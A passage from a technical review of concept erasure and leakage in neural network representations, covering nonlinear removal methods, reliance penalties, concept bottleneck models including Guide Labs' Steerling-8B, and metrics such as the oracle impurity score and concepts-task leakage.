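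The theorem also allows a linear reader some success, because accuracy is not a convex loss. A straight line can separate one of the four points from the rest and so classify three of them correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about the AUC, which measures ranking. Suppose a unit is 0 for every man, −1 for three quarters of women and 3 for the other women. Both groups average zero, but a randomly chosen woman has a lower value than a randomly chosen man 75% of the time.

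### Nonlinear removal

One response is to replace the linear probe with a neural network. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses the gradients of such a probe to move each representation to a point where the probe can no longer predict its class. This doesn't reduce the number of dimensions, but it still depends on a particular probe.

Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, use no probe during training. Their method, KRaM, starts from the rate-distortion function R(Z), which estimates how many bits it takes to store a set of vectors Z to within a given error. Vectors that spread out in many directions need more bits. A second quantity, R(Z|K), is the same function with a table K of label similarities built in. For a yes-or-no property, it counts only the similarity between vectors that share a label. A neural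 network transforms the representations so as to maximise

R(Z|K) − λ · |R(Z) − b|

where b is the number of bits that the original representations needed. The first term pushes examples with the same label apart. If that were all, the whole cloud of points could expand and the two groups might stay separate. The second term keeps the size of the cloud roughly constant, so the groups have to mix.

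The next table gives the results for GloVe vectors and for BERT representations of tweets. Every probe was a neural network. "Neighbours kept" is the share of the half of the dataset nearest to each word that stays the same, and random vectors would score 0.50.

| Method | GloVe: gender recovered | GloVe: neighbours kept | Tweets: race recovered | Tweets: sentiment right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 1.00 | 87.7% | 75.5% |
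| Nullspace projection | 86.3% | 0.85 | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| KRaM | 52.6% | 0.65 | 54.0% | 72.4% |

KRaM hid the properties much better but also lost more of the other information. The GloVe vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.48. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues say it is an open question how much information must be lost to remove a property completely. They also measure success by whether a probe fails, so another method might still recover the property.

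Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a partial answer. They train an encoder that turns a representation X into a new one, Z, and a decoder that has to rebuild X from Z and the label of the unwanted property N. The loss is

L = (reconstruction error) + λ · HSIC(Z, N)

HSIC measures statistical dependence. With a suitable kernel, its true value is zero only if Z and N are independent, so it also captures nonlinear relationships. The decoder already receives N, so the encoder needs to pass on only the remaining information.

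The four-point example shows the ideal outcome. The encoder outputs only a, and the decoder uses a and s to rebuild both units, a and a·s. Z carries no information about s, and all the other information survives.

Simai and colleagues prove that this outcome is the best possible whenever reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of N. With discrete variables and a deterministic encoder, the argument is short:

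I(X;Z) = H(Z) = H(Z|N) = H(X|N) − H(X|Z,N) = H(X|N)

The second step uses independence, and the last uses perfect reconstruction, which makes H(X|Z,N) zero. For any other Z independent of N, the subtracted term H(X|Z,N) is zero or positive, so no such representation can retain more information about X.

The proof relies on the strong assumption that X combines N with other content that is independent of N. If most nurses in the data are women, profession partly predicts gender, and no representation can keep all the information about profession while being independent of gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge this conflict, and in their simulations a small dependence caused only a small loss. They also report a better trade-off than earlier methods on the biographies, where profession and gender are correlated. But the theorem describes the ideal optimum, and they do not claim that training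 on a finite sample will reach it.

Belrose and colleagues had been more pessimistic. They conjectured that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear probe from detecting a property while preserving the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the property in encrypted form, and neither a probe nor a measure of statistical dependence would be likely to detect it from a limited sample.

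The new representation Z follows the prescribed code only if the designer adds the concept loss again. If a concept correlates with the nuisance, the designer must also require Z to be independent of the nuisance only among examples with the same concept values, for the same reason as in adversarial training.

### Leaving the property unused

Removal may be unnecessary if the only concern is the network's answer. A résumé screener can represent an applicant's gender without using it, just as a person can notice something and disregard it. Fel and colleagues, who work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, train for this directly by penalising reliance. Their loss is

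L = L_task + λ · E[ν(z)²]

where ν(z) measures how much the task head's score f(z) depends on the unwanted direction v. They tried several measures, three of which are shown here. The values in the last column are for the head f(z) = 0.5z₁ + 2z₂, the direction v = (1, 0) and the representation z = (3, 1).

| Penalty | ν(z) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇f(z)·v, how fast the score changes along v | 0.5 |
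| Gradient times input | (∇f(z)·v)(z·v), that rate times the position along v | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Shuffle | f(z_swap) − f(z), the change in score when z takes another example's position along v | 0.5 × (−1 − 3) = −2 |

In the last row, z_swap is z − (z·v)v + (z̃·v)v, where z̃ is the other example, whose position along v is −1. For a linear head, all three measures are zero exactly when the head gives v no weight, provided the representations vary along v.

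For other heads, the gradient penalty and the effect of swapping outputs can differ. The head in the AND example changes its answer abruptly at 0.95. Its gradient is zero at the outputs 0.99 and 0.90, so the gradient penalty would be zero at both, but swapping one output for the other changes the answer.

Penalizing the use of v can lead to its removal if the encoder is also training. The encoder can make gradient times input zero by moving every representation to position zero along v. The head may still be as sensitive to v as before, but the representations no longer vary along it.

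The penalty's effect depends on which direction it uses. Take the layer with units (s + b, b) again. If the penalty uses the probe's direction, (1, −1), the head must give both units the same weight, so its score is proportional to s + 2b and still depends on the patient's sex. If the penalty uses the difference of means, (1, 0), the head can use only the second unit, b. Fel and colleagues found a similar difference on photographs of birds. With a frozen encoder and the gradient-times-input penalty, accuracy on the hardest group was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with a logistic probe's direction.

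### Birds on matching backgrounds

Those photographs come from a version of Waterbirds, a standard test in which a network must tell land birds from water birds but can use the background instead. Fel and colleagues built a training set of 2,066 birds in which every land bird appears on land and every water bird on water, so the labels don't show whether the task is to classify birds or backgrounds. The test set shows 256 other birds on both kinds of background. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the network's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

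The researchers found the background's direction by taking 64 more birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and averaging the difference between the two versions. They did not use the birds' class labels. When the encoder was also training, they recomputed the direction every 100 steps, because the encoder could otherwise start representing the background along another direction that the penalty did not cover.

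The network was DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision model, and in the main experiment all of its layers could change. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty and between 93% and 97.7% with penalties at the last layer, which is close to the accuracy of a network trained on balanced data. The penalties clearly work in this setting, but training with them also used information that the untreated network lacked. The 64 pairs show the effect of changing the background while keeping the bird the same, which no image in the training set can show. A hospital could not make similar pairs for sex or ethnicity, because it cannot change either one while keeping the patient the same.

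Fel and colleagues then used three probes to test whether the background was still readable. The original probe uses the direction from before training. The refitted linear probe learns a new direction on the finished network, and the refitted nonlinear probe is a neural network that is also trained on the finished network. If only the original probe fails, the background has moved to a different direction. If both linear probes fail and the nonlinear one succeeds, the background is still encoded nonlinearly.

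With the gradient penalty, the original probe's AUC at the last layer stayed near 1, so the head had stopped using the background even though the probe could still read it. With the most accurate penalties, both the original probe and the refitted nonlinear probe fell towards chance, which suggests that the encoder had largely stopped representing the background at that layer.

At block 9, an intermediate layer, worst-group accuracy under the penalties ranged from 85.9% (gradient times input) to 93.8% (shuffle), and the original probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher. LEACE, applied at the same layer, reduced the original probe's AUC to 0.44 and the refitted linear probe's to 0.59, both fairly close to chance, but the refitted nonlinear probe's AUC was above 0.98.

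The explanation is the same as for the four points, where the units always agree when s is 1 and always disagree when s is −1. LEACE made the average representations for land and water equal, but the units still varied together differently in the two groups. Later layers can turn such a pattern back into a difference in averages, and both linear probes had recovered within two layers. A designer who applies LEACE in the middle of a network therefore cannot assume that the answer is independent of the property.

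### Penalising influence from outside the code

A designer can also apply the idea of the shuffle penalty to whole units. An interchange intervention runs the network on one input but replaces some of its internal values with those it computes on another input. Interchange intervention training, an earlier method, uses these interventions to make a network follow a prescribed program. The designer assigns each variable of the program to part of the network. Training then swaps the same variable in the program and the network, and penalises the network if its answer differs from the program's.

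This method can enforce part of a prescribed code. Suppose the program for the AND example stores c in one unit and gets n from elsewhere in the network. On an input with c = 1 and n = 1, the method replaces the unit's value with its value from an input with c = 1 and n = 0. The program's answer stays 1, because c has not changed. If the network uses the leak, the unit changes from 0.99 to 0.90 and the network's answer becomes 0, so training penalises it. Penalising a direction could not do this, because the concept and the leak share a single unit.

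But the original method never swaps the units that have no role in the program, so the network can do part of its work there. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, address this with strict interchange intervention training. They swap the values of units outside the program as well, and penalise the network unless it still gives the correct answer for the original input:

L_strict = the average of Loss(y, answer after the swap)

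Here y is the correct answer for the original input. The researchers wanted small transformers with known inner workings to test tools for reverse-engineering networks. Their "units" were whole attention heads and layers. They compared the two forms of training on 16 tasks, and both produced networks that matched the program perfectly when the assigned parts were swapped. But swapping some of the other parts also changed the answers of networks trained with the original method, while it had little or no effect on those trained with the strict method.

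The result held when Gupta and colleagues replaced values with their averages, but when they replaced them with zeros, parts outside the program affected the answer. They note that many researchers consider the test with zeros unreliable, and that the strict loss allows outside parts to make a constant contribution. The loss also swaps only one part at a time. In principle, three outside parts could carry the same information and the answer could depend on the majority, so no single swap would change it. The networks were very small, and each performed only one task, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large model.

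Even after strict training, units outside the prescribed code can still carry information. For example, a unit can encode the patient's sex without being penalized, as long as swapping its value leaves the answer correct.

### When disuse is enough

Leaving unwanted directions unused is better when only the network's own answer matters, as when a radiologist wants to correct a concept and trust the new grade. It avoids the damage that Kumar and colleagues found nullspace projection can cause, and with some penalties an auditor can still read the nuisance from the layer and check that it has no effect. If the network's head is linear, applying LEACE to the layer just before it achieves something similar, because the head's average score is then the same for both groups.

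However, a designer can show disuse only for one head and the kinds of input tested. Anyone who trains a new head on the same layer can use the nuisance again. A hospital that shares its representations with other researchers therefore needs removal, and linear removal will not protect it from a recipient who trains a neural network on them. Nonlinear methods come closer to full removal, but their results still depend on the probes that the researchers tried or on a theorem about an ideal optimum.

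## The view that the rest should have its own channel

The remedies described so far remove surplus information or stop the task head from using it. Other researchers would keep that information in the network but move it out of the code. They argue that networks leak because concept lists are incomplete. An X-ray usually contains more diagnostic information than any list of named signs, so training rewards the encoder for adding the missing information to the concept values. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, think it is often infeasible to design a concept set that captures everything a task needs.

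In the AND example, adding a second unit for the nuisance n would let the head always be right while the first unit carried only the concept c. Havasi and colleagues added such a side channel to their hard CBMs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes the channel as letting the network learn the additional information explicitly.

A side channel removes the reward for leaking but does not penalise it. When Mahinpei and colleagues added a free unit for a missing concept, the other units still leaked. The side channel can also pick up the concepts themselves, and the head may then stop using the code. Designers therefore need a way to keep the contents of the code and the side channel separate.

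### Concept bottleneck generative models

Incomplete concept lists are a particular problem for models that generate images or text, because no list describes everything in a picture. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) put a concept layer in the middle of each of three kinds of generative model. The layer has a known part for the labelled concepts and an unknown part for everything else. They report that steering a model through this layer was in some cases ten times as effective as the alternatives they tested.

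To separate the parts, they add an orthogonality loss, which pushes the two vectors towards a right angle. It does this by minimising their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. But two vectors can be at right angles for every input and still carry the same information. For example, if the known part is (k, 0) and the unknown part is (0, k), their cosine similarity is always 0, even though both contain all of k.

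### The protein language model

Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, applied the design to protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden amino acids in the chain that makes up a protein. Their model had 718 concepts, such as molecular weight and how strongly the protein repels water, and came in four sizes from 24 million to 3 billion parameters.

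The encoder summarises the whole chain in one vector, and a small network uses that vector to predict a value for each concept. The model multiplies each value by a learned vector for that concept, which gives the known part. Another network computes the unknown part for each hidden position. A single linear layer then predicts the missing amino acid from both parts, so anyone can calculate how much each concept contributed.

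The researchers compared this model with two others that receive the concept values as extra input. They hid 5% of each chain, raised or lowered one of 14 concepts, and checked whether the completed protein had changed in the intended direction, which would happen about half the time by chance.

| Model | Right direction: 24M parameters | Right direction: 150M | Average change: 24M | Average change: 150M | Perplexity: 24M | Perplexity: 150M |
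|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts as input | 75.9% | 69.4% | 0.013 | 0.016 | 4.57 | 2.62 |
| Concepts as input, plus a concept predictor | 81.7% | 80.4% | 0.013 | 0.013 | 4.07 | 2.74 |
| Concept bottleneck | 97.4% | 98.1% | 0.049 | 0.047 | 4.29 | 3.20 |

The second row is the fairer comparison. In the first, the researchers hid random positions, while in the other two they hid the positions that most affected the concept. The bottleneck model still changed the concept more than three times as much. Its perplexity was worse at 150 million parameters, though the other two models had the advantage of receiving true concept values.

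These results show that the output layer uses the code, but they do not measure how much concept information remains in the unknown part. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the orthogonality loss "encourages, but does not guarantee" separation.

### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Ismail and Adebayo also co-founded Guide Labs, which has applied the idea on a much larger scale. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that it learns without labels. Guide Labs published the final recipe in June 2026 in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

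The named concepts came from the training text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the company grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts. A second model then labelled the whole training text in chunks of typically about 150 tokens. A label means only that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk.

For each token, the model computes a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers and splits it into three parts:

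h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, where kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the activation of a named concept and Kᵢ is its learned direction. The unknown part, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ, is the corresponding sum for the discovered concepts. The residual is what remains, ε = h − k̂ − û.

A linear output layer then gives every possible next word or word piece y a score, using a weight vector W_y:

score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

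For example, a score of 7 might consist of 3 from the named concepts, 5 from the discovered ones and −1 from the residual. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets a discovered concept by looking at the words whose scores the concept's direction raises most. These concepts belong to the side channel, not the prescribed code, because people can name them only after training.

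The three parts add up to h, so unless training drops or replaces one of them, the output layer receives the same input as in an ordinary model. The split alone therefore restricts nothing, and training has to give each part its role.

### The four losses

The model minimises

L = L_token + λ₁L_concept + λ₂L_indep + λ₃L_rec

with all three weights set to 1 in the main training run.

Steerling-8B learns by filling in hidden tokens. Its token loss, L_token, is the average of −log p(correct token) over the hidden positions, and it keeps the model good at predicting text.

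**Concept loss.** If k_t is a concept's activation at token t, the model's probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk is

P = 1 − Π(1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. With c as the true label, 1 or 0, the loss is

L_concept = −Σ [c log P + (1 − c) log(1 − P)]

summed over the named concepts. This keeps each activation tied to its name. But the labels prescribe one value per chunk, and the network computes one per token. A single strong activation anywhere in the chunk satisfies the loss, so the pattern within the chunk can carry other information.

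**Independence loss.** For a batch of B tokens, let Φ and Ψ be tables of k̂ and û, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. With d as the length of the hidden state, the loss is

L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(B − 1))

Each entry of ΨᵀΦ is proportional to the covariance between one coordinate of û and one of k̂. The loss sums the squares of these entries, so it penalizes an unknown part that duplicates the known one. It would penalize the copy that cosine similarity failed to detect, because the second coordinate of (0, k) varies exactly with the first coordinate of (k, 0).

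**Reconstruction loss.** Let k̂* be the known part computed from the true labels. The unknown part should then supply everything else:

L_rec = the average of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖² over the hidden positions

This keeps the model from leaving everything in the residual. When û matches its target, the definition of ε gives ε = k̂* − k̂, so the residual is zero only if the model also predicts the named concepts perfectly. Otherwise, the residual contains the correction to those predictions, which is information about the named concepts. Guide Labs omits this condition and states that the residual is zero when û matches its target.

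The reconstruction and independence losses can conflict. If h encodes "sports" along directions other than the assigned one, the reconstruction loss pushes the unknown part to copy that information, while the independence loss pushes against it. In the main run, neither loss changed the layers that compute h, so anything the unknown part left out went into the residual.

### Keeping each part in its role

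None of these losses prevents the token loss from putting other information into the named concepts' activations. To limit this, Guide Labs uses teacher forcing, which replaces k̂ with k̂* for a share of the training steps. On those steps, the output layer does not receive the model's own activations for these concepts, so the token loss cannot shape them. The share of these steps fell from 100% to 50% during the first half of the main run, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens.

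The company tested a lower minimum on models with about a billion parameters. A language model rated how well each concept's top words matched its name, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating reached about 3.7 with a minimum share of 50% but stayed near 2.6 when the share fell to zero, as one would expect if the token loss were changing what the concepts meant.

A second training run of 150 billion tokens then reduced the share to zero, because the finished model has no true labels to use. By the end of that run, the token loss could again shape the activations, limited only by the concept loss.

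The second run also kept only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones for each token. It raised the dropout rate from 10% to 30%, which made the residual less reliable because dropout sets values to zero at random during training. The company also split the independence loss into two halves, one between û and k̂ and one between ε and k̂, so that the residual could not carry the named concepts' information.

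An earlier version, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual, so the output layer received only k̂ + û. When Guide Labs later compared the two designs in its smaller models, removing the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from about 36% to 31%. If even 33,000 named concepts and three times as many discovered ones leave out useful information, a list of ten clinical signs probably does too.

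### What zero covariance misses

The independence loss detects only linear relationships. Suppose k is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and u = k².

| k | u | k × u |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The covariance is the average of k × u minus the product of the averages of k and u. Both terms are zero, so the covariance is zero. But k determines u completely, so the two share all 0.92 bits of information in u.

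If k is the sentiment of a text (negative, neutral or positive), u indicates whether the text is emotional. Setting k to 0 to make the output neutral would leave u at 1, so the output layer could still favour emotional words.

Guide Labs based its loss on HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which Simai and colleagues also use. It measures whether examples that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in the other. The designer chooses the measure of similarity, called a kernel. With a linear kernel, similarity is an inner product, and HSIC reduces to the squared covariance, which is zero here. With a kernel that is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, it becomes

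HSIC = Σ [p(k, u) − p(k)p(u)]²

which is 4/27, or about 0.15, in this example.

Guide Labs defends the linear kernel by arguing that the output layer is linear, so linear independence is exactly what attribution requires. But the three contributions add up to the score whether or not they are correlated. A linear layer can also use u directly, as the sentiment example shows.

The linear output layer may make some overlap necessary. Debot and Marra consider an answer that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear layer cannot compute this from the two concepts alone, so the model needs its side channel even though the concept list is complete. The side channel could supply the answer. If the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, the answer is uncorrelated with either concept, so the covariance penalty would not prevent this.

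### How well the parts separated

Guide Labs measured the model after each training run.

| Measure | After the first run | After the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Share of the prediction from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Match between concept names and top words (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 |

The size of the independence loss is hard to interpret on its own, because halving every number in û would cut the loss to a quarter without removing any information. How the loss changed during training is more informative. It stayed near zero for the first two thirds of the main run, then climbed to about 2.7 as the model relied more on its own concept predictions and received more heavily masked text. The company concluded that the known and unknown parts had begun to carry overlapping information, a problem its small-scale tests had not revealed.

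The share of the prediction from concepts is

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. With contributions of 3, 5 and −1, the share is 8/9, or 89%, although the named concepts supply only a third of the total. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. Contributions of 10, −10 and 2 give a share of 91%, but the first two cancel out and the whole score of 2 comes from the residual. A high share therefore does not show that the prescribed code determines the output.

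Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo evaluated the earlier version with another measure, the probing gap. They trained probes to detect the same concepts from the concept representations and from the residual representations, then subtracted the residual AUC from the concept AUC. They report that the gap stayed positive as the models grew. A positive gap shows that the concepts are easier to detect from the concept representations, but they may also be easy to detect from the residual representations. For example, AUCs of 0.98 and 0.90 would give a positive gap of 0.08.

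Guide Labs reports that separation, the concepts' share of the prediction, concept detection and the match between names and words all improved with more computation. The company fitted these trends to small models whose training computation varied about 31-fold, then extrapolated them roughly 250-fold to Steerling-8B. The independence loss was 1.55, better than the predicted 2.19, and the concepts' share was 87.6%, slightly worse than the predicted 91.9%. The fits explain only half to three quarters of the variation among the small models, so the evidence supports the direction of the trends better than their exact form.

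### What the separate channels cost

On seven benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and mathematics, Steerling-8B scored 51.6% on average. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Guide Labs says these models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. They were also trained on different data, and most had a different basic design, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer.

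The company also trained small models with and without the layer. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo report that the layer in the earlier version caused a modest penalty that was the same at every amount of computation. The later report likewise describes a small, fixed offset.

However, its fitted curves do not quite show a fixed offset. Loss falls as a power of computation, and adding the layer changed the exponent from −0.053 to −0.072 for Steerling-8B's type of model. If that held, the layer would add less loss as models grew and would eventually reduce it. Guide Labs attributes the steeper curve to a handicap in the smallest models, where the concept layer makes up as much as 89% of the parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B. This is a good reason to expect the added loss to shrink, but measuring it at full size would require training an 8-billion-parameter model in the same way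 without the layer.

### Whether the model can ignore the code

The main objection to a side channel is that a wide one can carry everything the head needs, including the concepts, so the code can be accurate yet have no effect on the answer. Sun and colleagues used their adversarial reader to prevent this.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by replacing the channel's values with ones that do not depend on the input. One way to do this is to average the prediction over side-channel values from the training data. Their sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. They found that leading models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels. Adding a penalty on the difference between the predictions before and after the replacement made the models depend more on their concepts and respond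 better to corrections.

The score can't be used to tell whether the model ignores the code. In the AND example, one network could compute the answer from c in the code and n in the side channel, as intended. Another could put the finished answer in the side channel and ignore c. If a tie counts as 0, both networks answer 0 to every input when the side channel is off.

| Network | Accuracy | SIS | Accuracy with c set to the wrong value |
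|---|---|---|---|
| Uses c and n | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Ignores c | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Only the last column distinguishes them. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) recommends the test in that column, which is to give the network wrong concept values on purpose. If the concept set is complete, accuracy should fall to about chance, and any accuracy above that must come from the side channel. The paper also found that correcting concepts still improved models whose side channels leaked, so successful corrections are weak evidence that the side channel carries no concept information.

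Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the model's benchmark performance doesn't depend mostly on the residual, but the test leaves the discovered concepts in place. A stronger test would replace both the discovered concepts and the residual with values from other inputs, then change the named concepts and check whether the generated text changes to match.

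Steering provides some evidence that the named concepts matter. Guide Labs added a concept's direction to the hidden state and had a language model give the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for quality.

| Method | Concept score | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the first run | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept described in the prompt, after the first run | 0.91 | 1.59 |
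| Steering, after the first run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after the second run | 1.25 | 1.06 |

After the first run, steering made the model express a concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was worse. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the company steered toward them. In the second run, the company trained the model to respond to steering, and the scores for concept expression and text quality both improved.

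This method adds the direction in earlier layers, before the model splits the hidden state, so the change can reach the output through the discovered concepts or the residual as well as through the code. The protein model's results are stronger evidence about the effect of the code alone, since Ismail and colleagues changed the concept values themselves.

All the figures for Steerling-8B come from Guide Labs, the company that built it, and no independent test appears to have been published. Guide Labs has released the weights, so outside researchers could train new probes on the unknown part and the residual, or give the model wrong concept values.

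## When can information be called gone?

If outside researchers trained new probes on Steerling-8B and found no surplus information, they would still have to decide what that showed, because standards for removal differ. Supporters of hard codes are satisfied if surplus information cannot reach the task head, while supporters of information penalties want it out of the layer. In adversarial training, a nuisance variable counts as removed once one particular adversary network fails to detect it.

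The same experiment can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether information is gone. Almudévar and colleagues trained an ordinary CBM and an autoregressive hard CBM to recognise an object's shape in MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm images, and measured how much information each model's layer carried about the object's horizontal position, which the concepts did not cover. The uncertainty reduction ratio (URR) was 28.1% for the ordinary model and 28.2% for the hard one. But the ordinary model got the shape right 99.9% of the time and the hard model only 24.2%, because the hard model's head received rounded concepts. The surplus information was still present in the hard model's layer but no longer reached its answers.

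The common measures of leakage also give different results for the unit in the AND example, which follows the concept c but has decimals that depend on the nuisance n.

| Measure | Labels it needs | Result for the leaky unit |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | Concepts | 100%, so no sign of a leak |
| Accuracy after correcting the concept | Concepts and answers | Falls from 100% to 75% |
| Oracle impurity score | Concepts | 0, so no sign of a leak |
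| Surplus information about the answer | Concepts and answers | 0.5 bits |
| Surplus information about the nuisance | Concepts and the nuisance | 1 bit |

### Concept accuracy and accuracy after corrections

Concept accuracy is the share of concept values that are right after rounding. It needs no extra labels, and every paper on the subject reports it, but it is nearly useless for detecting leakage. In the experiments of Almudévar and colleagues, every model with a concept layer reached 100% concept accuracy on MPI3D and Shapes3D, the synthetic images of coloured shapes, yet the models' URRs ranged from 0% to 47%. Concept accuracy is still worth reporting because it can identify a useless layer that leaks nothing only because it always outputs the same values.

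Accuracy after corrections is more informative. A researcher corrects the concepts a few at a time and plots the error of the answer. If the error rises, the head was probably relying on something that the correction erased. Almudévar and colleagues saw the error rise in ordinary CBMs when they corrected many concepts. They reached the same conclusions whether they corrected the least confident concepts first or chose the order at random.

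The test can also miss a serious leak. On MPI3D and Shapes3D, corrections changed performance only slightly, although ordinary CBMs leaked heavily on both. Almudévar and colleagues attribute the small change to concepts that reveal little about the answer. On other datasets, the benefit of a correction can hide the damage. If correcting a concept fixes the answer for 10% of images and destroys useful leaked information for another 6%, accuracy still rises by four points, and the curve doesn't show the loss. Corrections also can't reveal information that the head never uses.

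The researcher also has to choose what value to set when correcting a soft unit, because the unit can output many values for "present". The usual practice, which goes back to Koh and colleagues, is to use the 5th percentile of the unit's outputs for "absent" and the 95th for "present". A different choice may give a different curve for the same model, so a comparison between two models needs the same rule for both.

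### Impurity scores

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues proposed two other measures in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). Both check whether units carry information about the wrong concepts.

For the oracle impurity score (OIS), a researcher trains a small model to predict each concept from each unit and records its AUC. With the 112 concepts of CUB, this takes 12,544 models. Let A be the table of results, and let B be the same table with the true concept labels in place of the units. For k concepts,

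OIS = 2‖A − B‖ / k

where ‖A − B‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the tables. Subtracting B allows for concepts that are correlated anyway, such as tumour grade and stage.

The OIS needs only the concept labels, which the designer already has. But it can detect a nuisance only if the nuisance also helps to predict one of the other concepts. The AND example has only one concept, so each table contains a single AUC, which is 1, and the score is zero.

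The niche impurity score is meant to detect information spread over several units. For each concept, it measures how well the concept can be predicted from all the units outside its niche, which is the set of units most closely tied to that concept. A high score means that an overseer who corrects the niche may leave the old value readable elsewhere in the layer. The score is harder to interpret when concepts are correlated, because even a flawless stage unit then helps to predict grade. This score, too, gives little information about nuisances outside the concept set.

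### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues use information theory to measure two kinds of leakage. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures surplus information that helps with the answer, and interconcept leakage (ICL) measures surplus information about other concepts. A designer may care much more about one than the other, since a grade unit that also reveals stage can mislead a doctor even if the final diagnosis is right.

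In their simplest form, the two kinds of surplus are

I(Zᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y) and I(Zᵢ;Cⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)

where Zᵢ is the unit for concept Cᵢ, Cⱼ is another concept and Y is the answer. In the AND example, the unit carries all 0.81 bits of information about the answer and the true concept carries 0.31, so the first difference is 0.5 bits. For the second, suppose that grade and stage are yes-or-no labels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that agree nine times in ten. A flawless grade unit carries 0.53 bits about stage. If the unit reveals stage completely, it carries 1 bit, and the difference is 0.47.

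Simple differences like these have a weakness. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Z;Y) − I(C;Y) = I(Z;Y|C) − I(C;Y|Z)

The first term on the right is the leakage about the answer. The second is the information about the answer that the concept contains and the unit does not. These terms can cancel. If the unit in the AND example output n and ignored c, it would carry 0.31 bits about the answer, as much as the true concept. The difference would then be zero, even though the unit would have nothing to do with its concept. Concept accuracy would reveal this, since the unit would match c only half the time. A difference of this kind therefore has to be read together with concept accuracy or replaced with the conditional quantity.

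In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and ICL strongly predict how models behave under interventions and outperform existing alternatives. That is a good reason to use them when the aim is a model that people can correct. It is weaker evidence about whether information is absent, because interventions reveal only the leakage that the head uses. A score could predict the effects of interventions perfectly and still miss all the leaked information that the head does not use.

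The paper's case study is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues say that these models have CTL by design, which is fair, since the vectors are meant to give the head more information than the labels contain. They also found interconcept leakage and a third form, which they call alignment leakage. Extra information about the answer improves accuracy, but interconcept leakage is harder to defend, because an overseer who corrects "grade" does not expect to change what the model has recorded about "stage".

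How much more these models leak than ordinary CBMs seems to depend on the data. Almudévar and colleagues found that concept embedding models had a higher URR than ordinary CBMs on MPI3D (43.2% against 28.1%) and CIFAR-10 (27.2% against 18.5%), about the same on CUB and AwA2, and a slightly lower one on Shapes3D (15.8% against 18.1%). But those figures cover only nuisances that help with the task. For scene orientation in Shapes3D, which was irrelevant to the task, the embedding model's URR was about twice the ordinary CBM's (40.9% against 20.6%).

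### What the oracle impurity score can show

Although the OIS tests only for information about the listed concepts, Almudévar and colleagues found that it tracked nuisance information well. They ranked their models by OIS and by URR, and found rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets, where 1 means the two orders are the same. They recommend the OIS for choosing γ, the strength of their penalty, because computing URR requires labels for the nuisances, which a designer may not have.

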